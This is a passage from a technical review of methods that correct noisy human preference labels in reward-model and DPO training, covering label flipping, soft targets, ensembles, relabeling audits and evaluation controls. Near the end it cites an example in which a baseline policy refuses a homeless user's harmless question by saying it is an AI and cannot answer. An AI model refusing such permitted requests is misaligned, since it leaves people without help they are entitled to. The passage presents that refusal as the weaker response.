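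Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the better response depends on several features, and annotators weigh those features slightly wrongly, so that their rule points 36 degrees away from the true one. If the features vary equally in every direction, the two rules disagree on 20% of pairs. The annotators mislabel exactly those pairs, so every label fits their rule. A model that learns this rule agrees with every label, and its estimate shows no errors even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. Starting RW-DPO from such a fit would leave it near the wrong rule.

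Their simulations include a milder version, in which flips were more common where an irrelevant feature had a high value. When that feature had a skewed distribution, the flips pulled the fit in the wrong direction. Plain DPO was 16 degrees off the true direction with 10% of labels flipped, 24 degrees with 20%, 37 degrees with 30% and 58 degrees with 40%. Averaged over the four flip rates, RW-DPO was 32 degrees off and plain DPO 34. They tuned every method on clean validation labels, and RW-DPO did best, but no method recovered the true direction at 40%.

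### Better labels on average, and a fifth of them ruined

The estimate can go wrong even when the labeling errors have no pattern, because the model's own errors can have one. For example, a dataset might contain 800 pairs in which the longer response is better and 200 in which the shorter one is. Annotators are right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair, and their mistakes are random, but the reward model responds only to length.

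The annotators choose the longer response in 560 of the 800 pairs where it is better and, by mistake, in 60 of the 200 where it is worse. That makes 620 choices out of 1,000, so the reward model gives the longer response a probability of 0.62 on every pair, which is a reward gap of 0.49. The model picks the better response in 800 pairs, while the annotators pick it in 700.

The model disagrees with 380 labels. Of these, 240 are wrong labels on pairs where the longer response is better, and 140 are correct labels on pairs where the shorter one is better. Flipping all the disputed labels raises overall accuracy whenever more than half of them are wrong. Here 63% are wrong, so flipping them raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. But on the 200 pairs where the shorter response is better, accuracy falls from 70% to 0%.

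The other adjustments do different amounts of damage. The table shows how much of the training signal, on average, goes to the better response.

| Treatment | All pairs (%) | Longer response better (%) | Shorter response better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels unchanged | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Disputed labels flipped | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Disputed pairs dropped | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Disputed pairs at half weight | 78 | 82 | 54 |
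| Target set to the model's probability | 57 | 62 | 38 |
| Target halfway between label and model | 64 | 66 | 54 |

Dropping the disputed pairs looks best overall, but the 60 pairs it leaves in the last column all have wrong labels. The two soft targets have low averages because they are hedged. The order a more capable model would learn from each kind of pair depends on whether the better response gets more than half of the signal. Half weight gives the better response a bare majority on the 200 pairs. Below a weight of 0.43, the 140 correct labels there carry less total weight than the 60 wrong ones.

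The adjustment can also do lasting harm. A stronger model that used more than length could have learned the right order from the original labels on both kinds of pair. Once a developer has flipped the labels, the same model would learn the wrong order on 200 pairs, because no correct labels remain for them. The drop in math scores that Gao and colleagues saw after discarding hard pairs may be a real example of this harm, since they attribute part of it to the missing math pairs.

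### The worked pair over repeated rounds

Many methods estimate the gaps again after training on the adjusted data. This resembles self-training, in which a model labels examples and then trains on its own labels. Its mistakes become training examples, which make the next version of the model more confident in them. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Its severity depends on the adjustment.

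The next table follows the worked pair, on which three in four people prefer A. Each round adjusts the original labels using the previous round's gap, then trains until the loss on this pair is as small as possible. The starting estimate is correct in one case, while in the other it has the right size but favors B, perhaps because B is longer.

| Adjustment | Gap after rounds 1, 2 and 3, starting from 1.10 | Gap after rounds 1, 2 and 3, starting from −1.10 |
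|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 |
| Target set to the estimated probability | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | −1.10, −1.10, −1.10 |
| Target halfway between label and estimate | 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | 0, 0.51, 0.79 |
| Agreement weight σ(Δ/2) | 1.65, 1.92, 2.06 | 0.55, 1.37, 1.79 |
| Signed margin | 2.20, 3.30, 4.39 | 0, 1.10, 2.20 |
| Disputed labels flipped | No finite gap, towards A | No finite gap, towards B |

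A soft target taken entirely from the model's estimate reproduces that estimate, including any errors. The halfway target keeps half of the human labels' influence, so it leaves a correct estimate unchanged and corrects a wrong one a little more each round.

Signed margins add the labels' log-odds, here 1.10, to the estimate in every round. After three rounds the model behaves as if 99 people in 100 preferred A. An agreement weight with a slope of one half adds 1.10 to only half of the last estimate, so the estimate levels off at 2.20.

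Flipping the labels that conflict with the estimate removes the minority's view if the estimate is right about what most people prefer, and the majority's view if it is wrong. Later rounds can't undo either result, because each new estimate conflicts with the same labels.

In the last column, margins and agreement weights both recover from the wrong start because the human labels still count in every round and each round fits this pair separately. The length-only model can't fit pairs separately because it gives every pair the same gap. On the 200 pairs where the shorter response is better, signed margins raise its preference for the wrong response from 0.49 to 0.98, then 1.47 and 1.96. An agreement weight with a slope of one half raises it towards 0.98. Each round increases the model's confidence on these 200 pairs as much as on the 800 where it is right.

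### What the proofs for RW-DPO assume

Most of these methods have no guarantee of finding the right labels. Luo and colleagues prove one for RW-DPO in a linear model, but the proof relies heavily on an assumption about the first fit. Before the method adjusts any weights, the angle between plain DPO's estimate and the true preferences must already shrink to zero as the data grow. The estimated gaps can be too small or too large, because the method rescales them.

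They call this a real restriction on the errors. They argue, but do not prove, that random flips at any rate below one half should satisfy it when the features are symmetric. Flips that depend on the features can violate it even when they affect only a minority of labels.

The starting point matters because the likelihood is the same for a model that treats every label as correct and one with exactly opposite preferences that treats every label as reversed. RW-DPO's penalty favors the solution that treats most labels as correct, and the method starts from the DPO fit so that training converges to that solution.

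The theorem also doesn't show that more rounds help. Its upper limit on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with each round, so a limit of 1 degree becomes more than 11 degrees after two rounds. The actual error may well be smaller, but the guarantee covers only a fixed number of rounds. The theorem doesn't cover the settings Luo and colleagues used for their language model, because suspect pairs there keep weights above one half. With such weights, the best they expect is a bias about as large as the flip rate.

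A developer can't verify the assumption from the training labels alone. In the case where the annotators' rule is 36 degrees off, the labels fit the wrong direction perfectly.

### Whether several models reveal a shared error

If one model can be confidently wrong, a second opinion might expose it. The difficulty is that an ensemble's spread measures only the errors its members don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two parts for a set of models that score on a common scale. Let v be the variance of each model's error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two models. With J models, the variance of the error in their average score is

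v·[1/J + ρ·(J−1)/J],

and the expected disagreement, meaning the squared spread, is

v·(1−ρ)·(J−1)/J.

The two add up to v. For models of a given accuracy, a smaller spread therefore means a larger error left in the average.

| Correlation between errors, ten models | Error left in the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10v | 0.90v | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55v | 0.45v | 1.8 |
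| 0.9 | 0.91v | 0.09v | 1.1 |

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find a shared error. Suppose that ten models all score a response 0.5 too high for using a bulleted list. Their scores would be the same if the models were accurate and people valued lists 0.5 more. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish these cases, and noise in that evidence looks just like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two reference models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to most preference data.

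Ensembles still help somewhat. In one test on math questions, picking responses by the average score of five models instead of one model's score raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points. In another test, though, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

#### Members that share a pretrained model

The most common ensembles have members that differ the least. *RewardUQ* notes that ensembles are still the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models, and that members of the simplest ones differ only in their random seed. The Fudan ensemble is similar, since its members differed only in training order.

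Gleave and Irving tested whether the spread of such an ensemble's predictions shows where the ensemble is wrong. They needed to know the true preference shares, so they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new final layer and was trained on a random half of the pairs.

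The rank correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. In a separate experiment, labeling the pairs with the largest spread worked no better than labeling random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model made the members too similar. They speculate that thousands of members might be enough, but didn't test this.

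*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes a more favorable view of ensemble disagreement. It describes ten reward models built on one small Gemma model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, or about 2,000 each. The paper concludes that their disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what they learned, not superficial noise. Even if that is true, the disagreement may not expose errors the models share. Because the ten differ in so few parameters, they all rely on the same internal representation of a response, and anything it leaves out is missing from all ten.

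In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 for each task and size, and all 25 had similar accuracy on validation data.

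When one reward model picked the best of many responses to a prompt, other reward models from the same pretrained version also scored its picks highly. Reward models from other pretrained versions scored the same picks significantly lower, and the gap remained with larger models. Two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Agreement among models that share their pretraining is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

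An ensemble of five models with different pretraining worked better than an ensemble of five with the same pretraining. On Reddit summaries, with the largest models, responses picked by the more diverse ensemble beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

However, even the members of the diverse ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy to score well with such an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Chosen and rejected responses used lists about equally often, so the labels showed no preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. These biases should matter less when models score existing pairs,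 because optimization had pushed the policies far from the original responses. They would still tilt the estimate on any pair in which only one response is a list or one summary is much longer.

#### Members from different developers

Mixing models from different companies should help more, but these models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, three models with the average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

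*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 math problems and on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. On inspection, four of those six were real failures, and in each the models had made the same mistake for the same reason, such as leaving out the same part of a chemical name. Unanimity is a much stricter test than a majority, which partly explains the difference from the legal questions. The math and science questions also have checkable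 answers, which preference pairs often lack, so every model can share a bias toward length or confident wording without anyone being able to point to the error.

### Remedies and what they leave untouched

Held-out scoring can't correct a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. If we split the 1,000 pairs in the length example into five folds, each model still trains on 800 pairs in which annotators chose the longer response about 62% of the time, so its predictions conflict with the same labels.

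In this example, held-out scoring is riskier for flipping. If training on a pair's own label added 0.6 to its gap, as in the earlier illustration, a correct label for a shorter response would move from −0.49 to 0.11 and would not be flipped. Neither would any of the wrong labels on the other pairs, so flipping would change nothing. Held-out scoring leaves both kinds of label open to flipping. Models trained on separate parts of the data also still share their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, used one to train the policy and the other to measure it, and may still have underestimated how far the policy exploited the scores.

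Pretraining each model in the ensemble separately addresses that problem but costs much more. The largest models that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained had 3 billion parameters, and few developers could pretrain several large models just to check labels. The benefit also depends on the task. When the reward was for factual consistency, separately pretrained ensembles did little better than ensembles whose models shared the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues think every model had found the same simple strategy of favoring short answers.

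Freezing the estimate before training, as MADPO does, keeps the margin from growing over repeated rounds. In the table of rounds, a signed margin based on a frozen estimate would stay at 2.20 instead of reaching 4.39. But if the estimate started on the wrong side, the margin would stay at zero, whereas a refreshed estimate would recover. RW-DPO provides some evidence for refreshing. Of the pairs it marked as suspect, 17 to 42% had been flipped after one pass over the data, and 24 to 50% after a second. Those flips were random, however, and when errors follow a pattern, more training also strengthens the pattern.

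A cap limits how much the estimate can change. A cap on each pair, such as the halfway target or a minimum pair weight, keeps part of the human label in every round. Another cap limits the share of labels that a developer corrects. Luo and colleagues recommend being suspicious of a method that reverses far more labels than could plausibly be wrong. In the length example, the model disputes 38% of labels when only 30% are wrong, but a developer would need to know the error rate to notice the excess.

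Suppose the developer does know it and flips only 300 labels. Every disputed label has the same gap, so the choice among them is arbitrary. On average, 189 of the flips correct a wrong label and 111 make a correct label wrong. Overall accuracy reaches 78%, but accuracy on the 200 pairs where the shorter response is better falls to about 15%. With a limit of 100 flips, accuracy on those pairs is still 52%, but overall accuracy rises only from 70% to 73%.

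## Checking the estimates and the trained model

To choose a good cap on corrections or a good threshold for flipping, a developer needs a good estimate of how many flagged labels are wrong. The reward models' scores can't provide this estimate because they don't show errors that all the models share. New annotators can provide it if there are enough of them and they are asked the right question.

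### Relabeling a sample

In the simplest audit, new annotators judge which response is better in each of a random sample of flagged pairs. They don't see the original label or the model's scores, and the two responses appear in random order. Suppose they reject 120 of 200 labels, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6·0.4/200), about 3.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 53 and 67%. Flipping a group of labels helps only if more than half are wrong, so this result narrowly supports flipping. With 50 pairs, the number that Yeh and Li read from HelpSteer2, the range would be 46 to 74%, which extends below half.

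A single rejection rate for all flagged pairs can hide large differences between bands of gaps. GPT-4 rejected about 84% of the labels in the Fudan group's lowest band but only 46% of those with gaps near zero. It is better to sample each band separately and flip labels only in bands where the rejection rate is clearly above one half.

Unflagged pairs belong in the sample too, because they show errors the model missed. In HH-RLHF, the ensemble disagreed with about 38,000 of the 153,000 training labels. If an audit found that 60% of those labels and 15% of the others were wrong, there would be about 22,800 bad labels among the flagged pairs and 17,250 among the rest. The flags would catch only 57% of the errors.

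A harder problem is that a new annotator's choice can't be treated as the correct answer. On the worked pair, a calibrated model flags every label for B. A new annotator picks A 75% of the time, so the audit counts 75% of those labels as wrong although nobody made a mistake. Using a majority vote of several new annotators makes this worse, because the majority picks A more than 75% of the time.

| Flagged pair | One new annotator rejects the label | Majority of five rejects it | All five reject it |
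|---|---|---|---|
| A slip, which 98 people in 100 would reject | 98% | Over 99% | 90% |
| The worked pair, labeled B | 75% | 90% | 24% |
| An even split | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| A good label, which 10 people in 100 would reject | 10% | 1% | Almost never |

Two new labels per pair are enough to distinguish mistakes from differences of taste, at least across the whole group of flagged pairs. Suppose again that new annotators reject 60% of the labels. If people split 60 to 40 against the label on every flagged pair, both annotators would reject it on 36% of pairs. If 60% of the labels were clear mistakes and the rest clearly right, both would reject the label on 60% of pairs. With 200 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Most real groups will fall in between.

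This works only if the two new annotators don't repeat the first one's mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the assertiveness and complexity of language model outputs and found that assertive wording skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. A confidently worded false claim that fooled the first annotator may also fool the next two, and the audit would then count the reward model's correct flag as a false alarm. On factual prompts, the annotators need time and a search engine to check the claims.

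An audit also has to ask the same question the original annotators answered. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, while MultiPref's compared two responses directly. An audit of HelpSteer2 that asked for a direct comparison would probably report many errors that come only from the change of question.

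### Mistakes, tastes and pairs with two bad answers

The University of Wisconsin–Madison group that proposed pairing annotators with a committee of reward models also examined part of Anthropic's HH data by hand. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, they describe letting their annotators answer that both responses were good or both were bad, which the original annotators couldn't do. The researchers sorted the unreliable pairs by cause.

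| Cause | Pairs on which the new annotators disagreed | Pairs they agreed were both bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original label is a clear mistake | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, or too little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

Of the disagreements between annotators, 94% came from the question or from what people value. In one example, a user wants a program to read e-books aloud. The chosen response asks about budget and file format, and the rejected one names some programs. Either choice is reasonable, so flipping the label would only replace one reader's taste with another's.

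The 2% doesn't measure how many mistakes are in the dataset, because people tend to agree about a clear mistake, so most such pairs would fall outside both columns. The researchers print one such pair from a conversation about dating. The user likes the idea of board games and asks for other suggestions, but the chosen response offers more about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

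In the last column, neither label is useful. One prompt asks whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night, and both responses give practical advice. An annotator forced to choose between them probably did so more or less at random, so a reward model's disagreement with that choice gives no information about harm. If the audit form had only two options, the new annotators would also have to guess. A "both are bad" option lets the developer identify which pairs to drop.

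### Comparing gaps with shares

Relabeling also shows whether the size of the reward gap reflects how strongly people prefer one response over the other. The developer sorts the pairs by reward gap Δ, collects several labels on each, and compares the predicted share of people who prefer a given response, σ(Δ), with the share who chose it. At a gap of 1.10, 75% of people should choose that response.

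Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this check with the individual annotations in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, testing on 500 held-out pairs from each. They trained one reward model to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly, after combining each response's scores across annotators. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where the annotators agreed and 1.22 on contested pairs. On the most contested pairs, where some annotators strongly preferred one response and some the other, the average gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. A developer can't tell from such a gap whether a disputed label is a mistake or a minority preference.

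Zhang and colleagues then trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, which should teach a model where people differ. For a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, the average probability of the favored response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model became less confident on both kinds of pair, and they concluded that its predictions for contested pairs still looked much like those for agreed ones. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and so can represent a response some people love and others dislike, separated the two better. It was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to rank a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one.

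Few datasets have four labels per pair. A cheaper check is to ask annotators which of two pairs has the clearer winner, as in the preferences-over-preferences method, and count how often the reward gaps put the two pairs in the same order. This tests whether the gaps rank pairs correctly by strength, which is enough for sorting them, but not whether a gap of 1.10 corresponds to a 75% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response.

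### Pipelines that keep people in the loop

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline included human checks during curation, whereas an audit checks estimates after they are finished. Its first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs from public datasets. In each round, annotators labeled a "gold" set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code, and they could consult language models but not leave the decision to them. Language models labeled a larger "silver" set, guided by similar gold pairs. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.

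The pipeline then searched for more pairs like those the reward model got wrong. For each gold pair, it retrieved up to eight similar unlabeled pairs, depending on the probability p that the model gave to the human choice. It retrieved all eight if p was at most one half, and otherwise 8·(1−p), rounded up. For example, it retrieved two pairs when p was 0.75 and one when p was 0.95. Because the search favors pairs the model is likely to get wrong, it finds weak spots efficiently, but error rates measured on those pairs would overstate the error rate for the whole dataset. A developer who needs the overall rate still has to draw a random sample.

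The second stage had no human checks. It kept pairs on which the first stage's best reward model was confident enough and sent the rest to models for further checking. This resembles the filtering that the earlier methods rely on, but the team put all the originally human-labeled pairs through the first stage, so the second stage judged only labels that no person had given. The pipeline therefore shows how to extend human judgment to tens of millions of pairs, though it doesn't test whether a reward model should overrule a person.

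The Skywork team kept 26 million of 40 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without margins or weights. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The team also reports that removing the human labels or the guidance based on them made the results worse. Among reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the variants with modified losses all had lower averages than Skywork's own model with the plain loss. The team cautions that this result covers only one family of models, but it is useful to set against the gains that papers on margins report.

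One weakness is that the annotators worked from criteria that a language model had written for each pair, which they could edit. This makes labels more consistent where people would otherwise apply different criteria, but it also means the gold labels aren't independent of the models they are used to check.

### The Fudan validation sets

A sound estimate can still lead to a harmful adjustment, so the trained model should be tested separately. Wang and colleagues found that their ordinary reward model peaked higher than the others on the original validation labels, but not on GPT-4's labels or on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed, and concluded that it had fitted noise.

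How much the three validation sets differ matters for that argument, and the accuracies allow a rough estimate. Most of the time the models scored somewhere between 66 and 71% on each of the first two sets, and about 80% on the third. On a pair where the human label and GPT-4's conflict, a model that matches one must miss the other, so its accuracies on those pairs add up to 1. If the labels agree on a share a of the pairs, the two overall accuracies add up to

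2·0.80·a + (1 − a).

A sum of about 1.38 gives a value of about 0.63 for a, so GPT-4 seems to have disagreed with more than a third of the human labels. That is far more than the 9% by which the group's annotators differed from GPT-4 when judging responses. On the labels GPT-4 disagreed with, the reward models matched the annotators about half the time.

In their January report, Wang and colleagues divided the validation pairs into 20 groups by preference strength and found that the methods differed mainly on the ambiguous pairs and the possibly mislabeled ones. Flipping and soft labels made a reward model match the labels on those pairs less often and the labels on the remaining pairs more often. The improvement on the remaining pairs is encouraging. The lower match on the others is almost to be expected, because the strength estimates used to sort the validation pairs come from the same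 kind of model that decided which training labels to change. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether those labels are wrong, which a relabeling audit could check.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. The January report tracked the probabilities that two reward models gave to the labeled choice, one trained on ordinary labels and one with the lowest 10% flipped. In both, nearly all the probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1, on validation pairs as well as training pairs. This took about 5,000 steps for the flipped version and about 10,000 for the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues took the faster convergence as a sign that the model had learned people's true intent. But a model that is right about 70% of the time and almost always close to certain is badly calibrated, and flipping made this happen sooner. The group trained its policies with each reward model after one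 pass, at about 4,800 steps.

### What the trained policies won

Wang and colleagues compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model. For each of four measures, GPT-4 Turbo compared the two policies' responses to 100 prompts. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reward model's labels | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
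|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Lowest labels flipped | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipped, with adaptive margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels σ(μ̂) | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

A sign test leaves out the ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. For the soft labels on harmful prompts, the split was 69 to 7 and the probability is close to zero. On helpfulness, the split was 24 to 16 and the probability is 27%, so that result can't be distinguished from chance. Eight of the sixteen results pass the test at the usual 5% level: all four on harmful prompts, three on Reddit summaries, one on news summaries and none of the four on helpfulness. If the true split were 60 to 40, the test would need about 200 comparisons without ties to detect it reliably, or about 500 prompts at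 this rate of ties.

The gain on harmful prompts is large, and the margin alone produced little of it. The gain may not all be in safety, though. GPT-4 was told to pick the response that was both more helpful and more harmless, so a policy could win on a harmful prompt without being any safer. In an example from the January report, a homeless user wants to live in a Walmart. The ordinary policy replies that it is an AI and can't answer. The policy trained with soft labels and a margin advises against it and suggests local organizations that help homeless people. The second response is plainly better, even though the first wasn't harmful.

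A second example, meant to illustrate helpfulness, concerns whether it is legal to put nails into a bat in Florida. The ordinary policy declines to give legal advice, and the adjusted one answers that making or using such a weapon is generally not legal. Before reinforcement learning, the same language model answered that making weapons for self-defense is generally legal unless a law prohibits it. The last two answers can't both be right, and a judge that rewards fuller, firmer answers may not detect which, if either, is correct.

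The adjusted policies also wrote longer responses. On Arena-Hard, the average response grew from 338 tokens with the ordinary reward model to 386 with soft labels, or 14%, and by 5 to 8% with the other three methods. Scores on that benchmark rose from 50 to between 52.0 and 55.3. Length doesn't explain all of this gain, because flipping alone scored 55.2 with 364 tokens, while flipping with a margin scored 52.0 with 366. Still, a comparison at equal length would be fairer. A developer can fit the win rate against the difference in length and take the fitted value at zero difference. This kind of correction removed about a third of the gain that Gao and colleagues reported for one of their Llama models.

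### Added flips and natural noise

Many of the later methods got their results on data in which researchers had flipped labels at random. The researchers then know which labels are wrong, but random flips differ from real noise in ways that favor the methods.

Random flips are equally common on clear and close pairs, whereas annotator disagreement is concentrated on close ones. For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs with a true gap of 3 and 100 with a true gap of 0.5. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, each group gets 20 flips, and those on clear pairs are easy to spot. If no labels are flipped and annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, about 5 labels in the first group and 38 in the second go against the majority. Nearly nine in ten of these minority labels are on close pairs, where even a perfect estimate of the gap isn't enough to identify them reliably,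 and many of them aren't mistakes.

Random flips are also easier to correct, because they have no pattern for a model to learn and the correct labels on similar pairs cancel them. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulations, measuring error as the distance between the fitted and true preferences relative to the size of the true ones. With random flips, RW-DPO cut the error from 0.632 for plain DPO to 0.381, or by 40%. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, it cut the error from 0.666 to 0.526, or by 21%. They tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a developer working with real annotations doesn't have.

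FA-DPO and PLC-DPO also showed no real gain in win rate on some datasets without added flips. A method that is very good at correcting random flips can therefore do little to improve training on the labels annotators give.

Datasets with several labels per pair allow a more realistic test. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations for MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. A researcher could train on one annotator's label for each pair and hide the other three. A label that the method corrects was probably a mistake if all three hidden labels disagree with it, and probably an honest opinion if they split. Three labels can't settle every case. On the worked pair, all three would pick A 42% of the time, so many sincere votes for B would look like mistakes. Over thousands of pairs, though, the counts would show whether a method mostly corrects mistakes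 or mostly removes minority opinions.

### A judge with the same tastes

Win rates come from a judge model, so an adjustment can raise them without correcting any wrong labels. For example, adjustments based on a reward model that favors length teach the policy to write longer responses. If the judge also overrates length, the win rate rises.

A judge's bias toward longer responses doesn't have to be strong to raise a policy's win rate. Suppose the adjusted policy's responses are as good as those of the policy it's compared with, but longer on 40% of prompts and the same length on the rest. A judge that picks the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time would give it a win rate of 0.4·0.7 + 0.6·0.5, or 58%. The four adjusted Fudan policies had win rates between 55.3% and 58.4% on MT-bench, a small set of open-ended questions.

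Different reward models are likely to favor similar responses because their base models and training data overlap so much. The Skywork team found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Luo and colleagues' experiments used a reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series as the judge. That series was trained on public preference data from more than 40 sources, which probably included UltraFeedback, the dataset whose labels RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were correcting. A corrected policy's agreement with such a judge is weaker evidence than its agreement with a person.

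Evaluation with judge models also hides the loss of minority views. Zhang and colleagues found that judge models consistently pick a winner on prompts where people disagree, and that they give lower scores to models that refuse requests some users find unsafe or that ask for clarification when a prompt is vague. Such a judge would not penalize a policy for turning every three-to-one preference into a certainty.

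There is some reassuring evidence that GPT-4 and people can agree well on which policy is better overall. In their January report, Wang and colleagues had both compare policies trained with a different technique, which adapts the reward model as the policy changes. Against an ordinary policy on harmful prompts, the adapted one had 54 wins and 15 losses when GPT-4 judged, and 58 and 18 when people did. On summaries the counts were 62 to 31 and 54 to 27, both two to one. But the group reports no such human comparison for the flipped and softened labels, where a shared taste would do the most damage.

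The choice of judge can change the measured win rate. On one set of questions, PLC-DPO's was about 16 points lower with Claude as the judge than with Skywork. The remedy is to use more than one judge, with different origins, and to have people judge a few hundred of the same comparisons without knowing which policy wrote which response. Prompts with checkable answers also help, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the judge's preferences.

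### Controls

Even a real gain may not come from the estimate, because an adjustment that changes labels also affects how confident the targets are, how fast the policy changes and how long its responses are. Comparing the adjustment with simpler ones that share those side effects isolates the estimate's contribution.

The first comparison is with flipping the same number of labels at random. The Fudan group flipped the 10% of its training labels with the lowest estimated preference strength, about 15,300, so the control flips 15,300 others. Random flips mostly spoil good labels, so this control is easy to beat, and a method that doesn't beat it has not identified which labels are wrong. For a method that uses weights, the control shuffles the same weights among the pairs. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections landed on flipped pairs no more often than chance and still raised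 win rates, which is a good reason to run the control. A stricter version replaces the ensemble with a crude rule, such as flipping the 15,300 pairs whose rejected response is longest relative to the chosen one. If that rule does as well, the ten reward models provide no benefit over measuring length.

Uniform smoothing instead matches the average target. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers the average target for the labeled response from 1 to 0.9, and so does smoothing every label with α = 0.1. If smoothing gives the same result as flipping selected pairs, the benefit came from less confident targets, not from choosing the right pairs. For margins, the equivalent control is a fixed margin equal to the average adaptive one.

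Soft labels need a third control, a policy trained with the ensemble's average score as its reward, because a model trained on σ(μ̂) is a copy of the ensemble. Wang and colleagues compared their policies with one trained on a single ordinary reward model and with the language model before reinforcement learning. Some of the soft labels' 64 to 28 lead on Reddit summaries may therefore come from averaging ten models, which Eisenstein and colleagues found helpful on the same kind of data without any change to the labels. Using the ensemble directly takes ten times as much computation for scoring during reinforcement learning. If it performs as well as the copy, the soft labels' only advantage over it is the saved computation.

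Finally, every result needs a breakdown by type of pair, because an overall gain can hide a collapse on one type. In the length example, flipping the disputed labels raised accuracy from 70 to 80% overall but reduced it to zero on one pair in five. Useful splits include helpfulness and harmlessness, whether the better response is the longer one, whether annotators agreed, and whether the prompt has a checkable answer. The test set has to be large enough to measure accuracy on each type. If a type makes up a fifth of 1,000 test pairs, its accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline. The test labels should come from people who judged the pairs blind, since a test set cleaned by the model that made the corrections would make those corrections look right.
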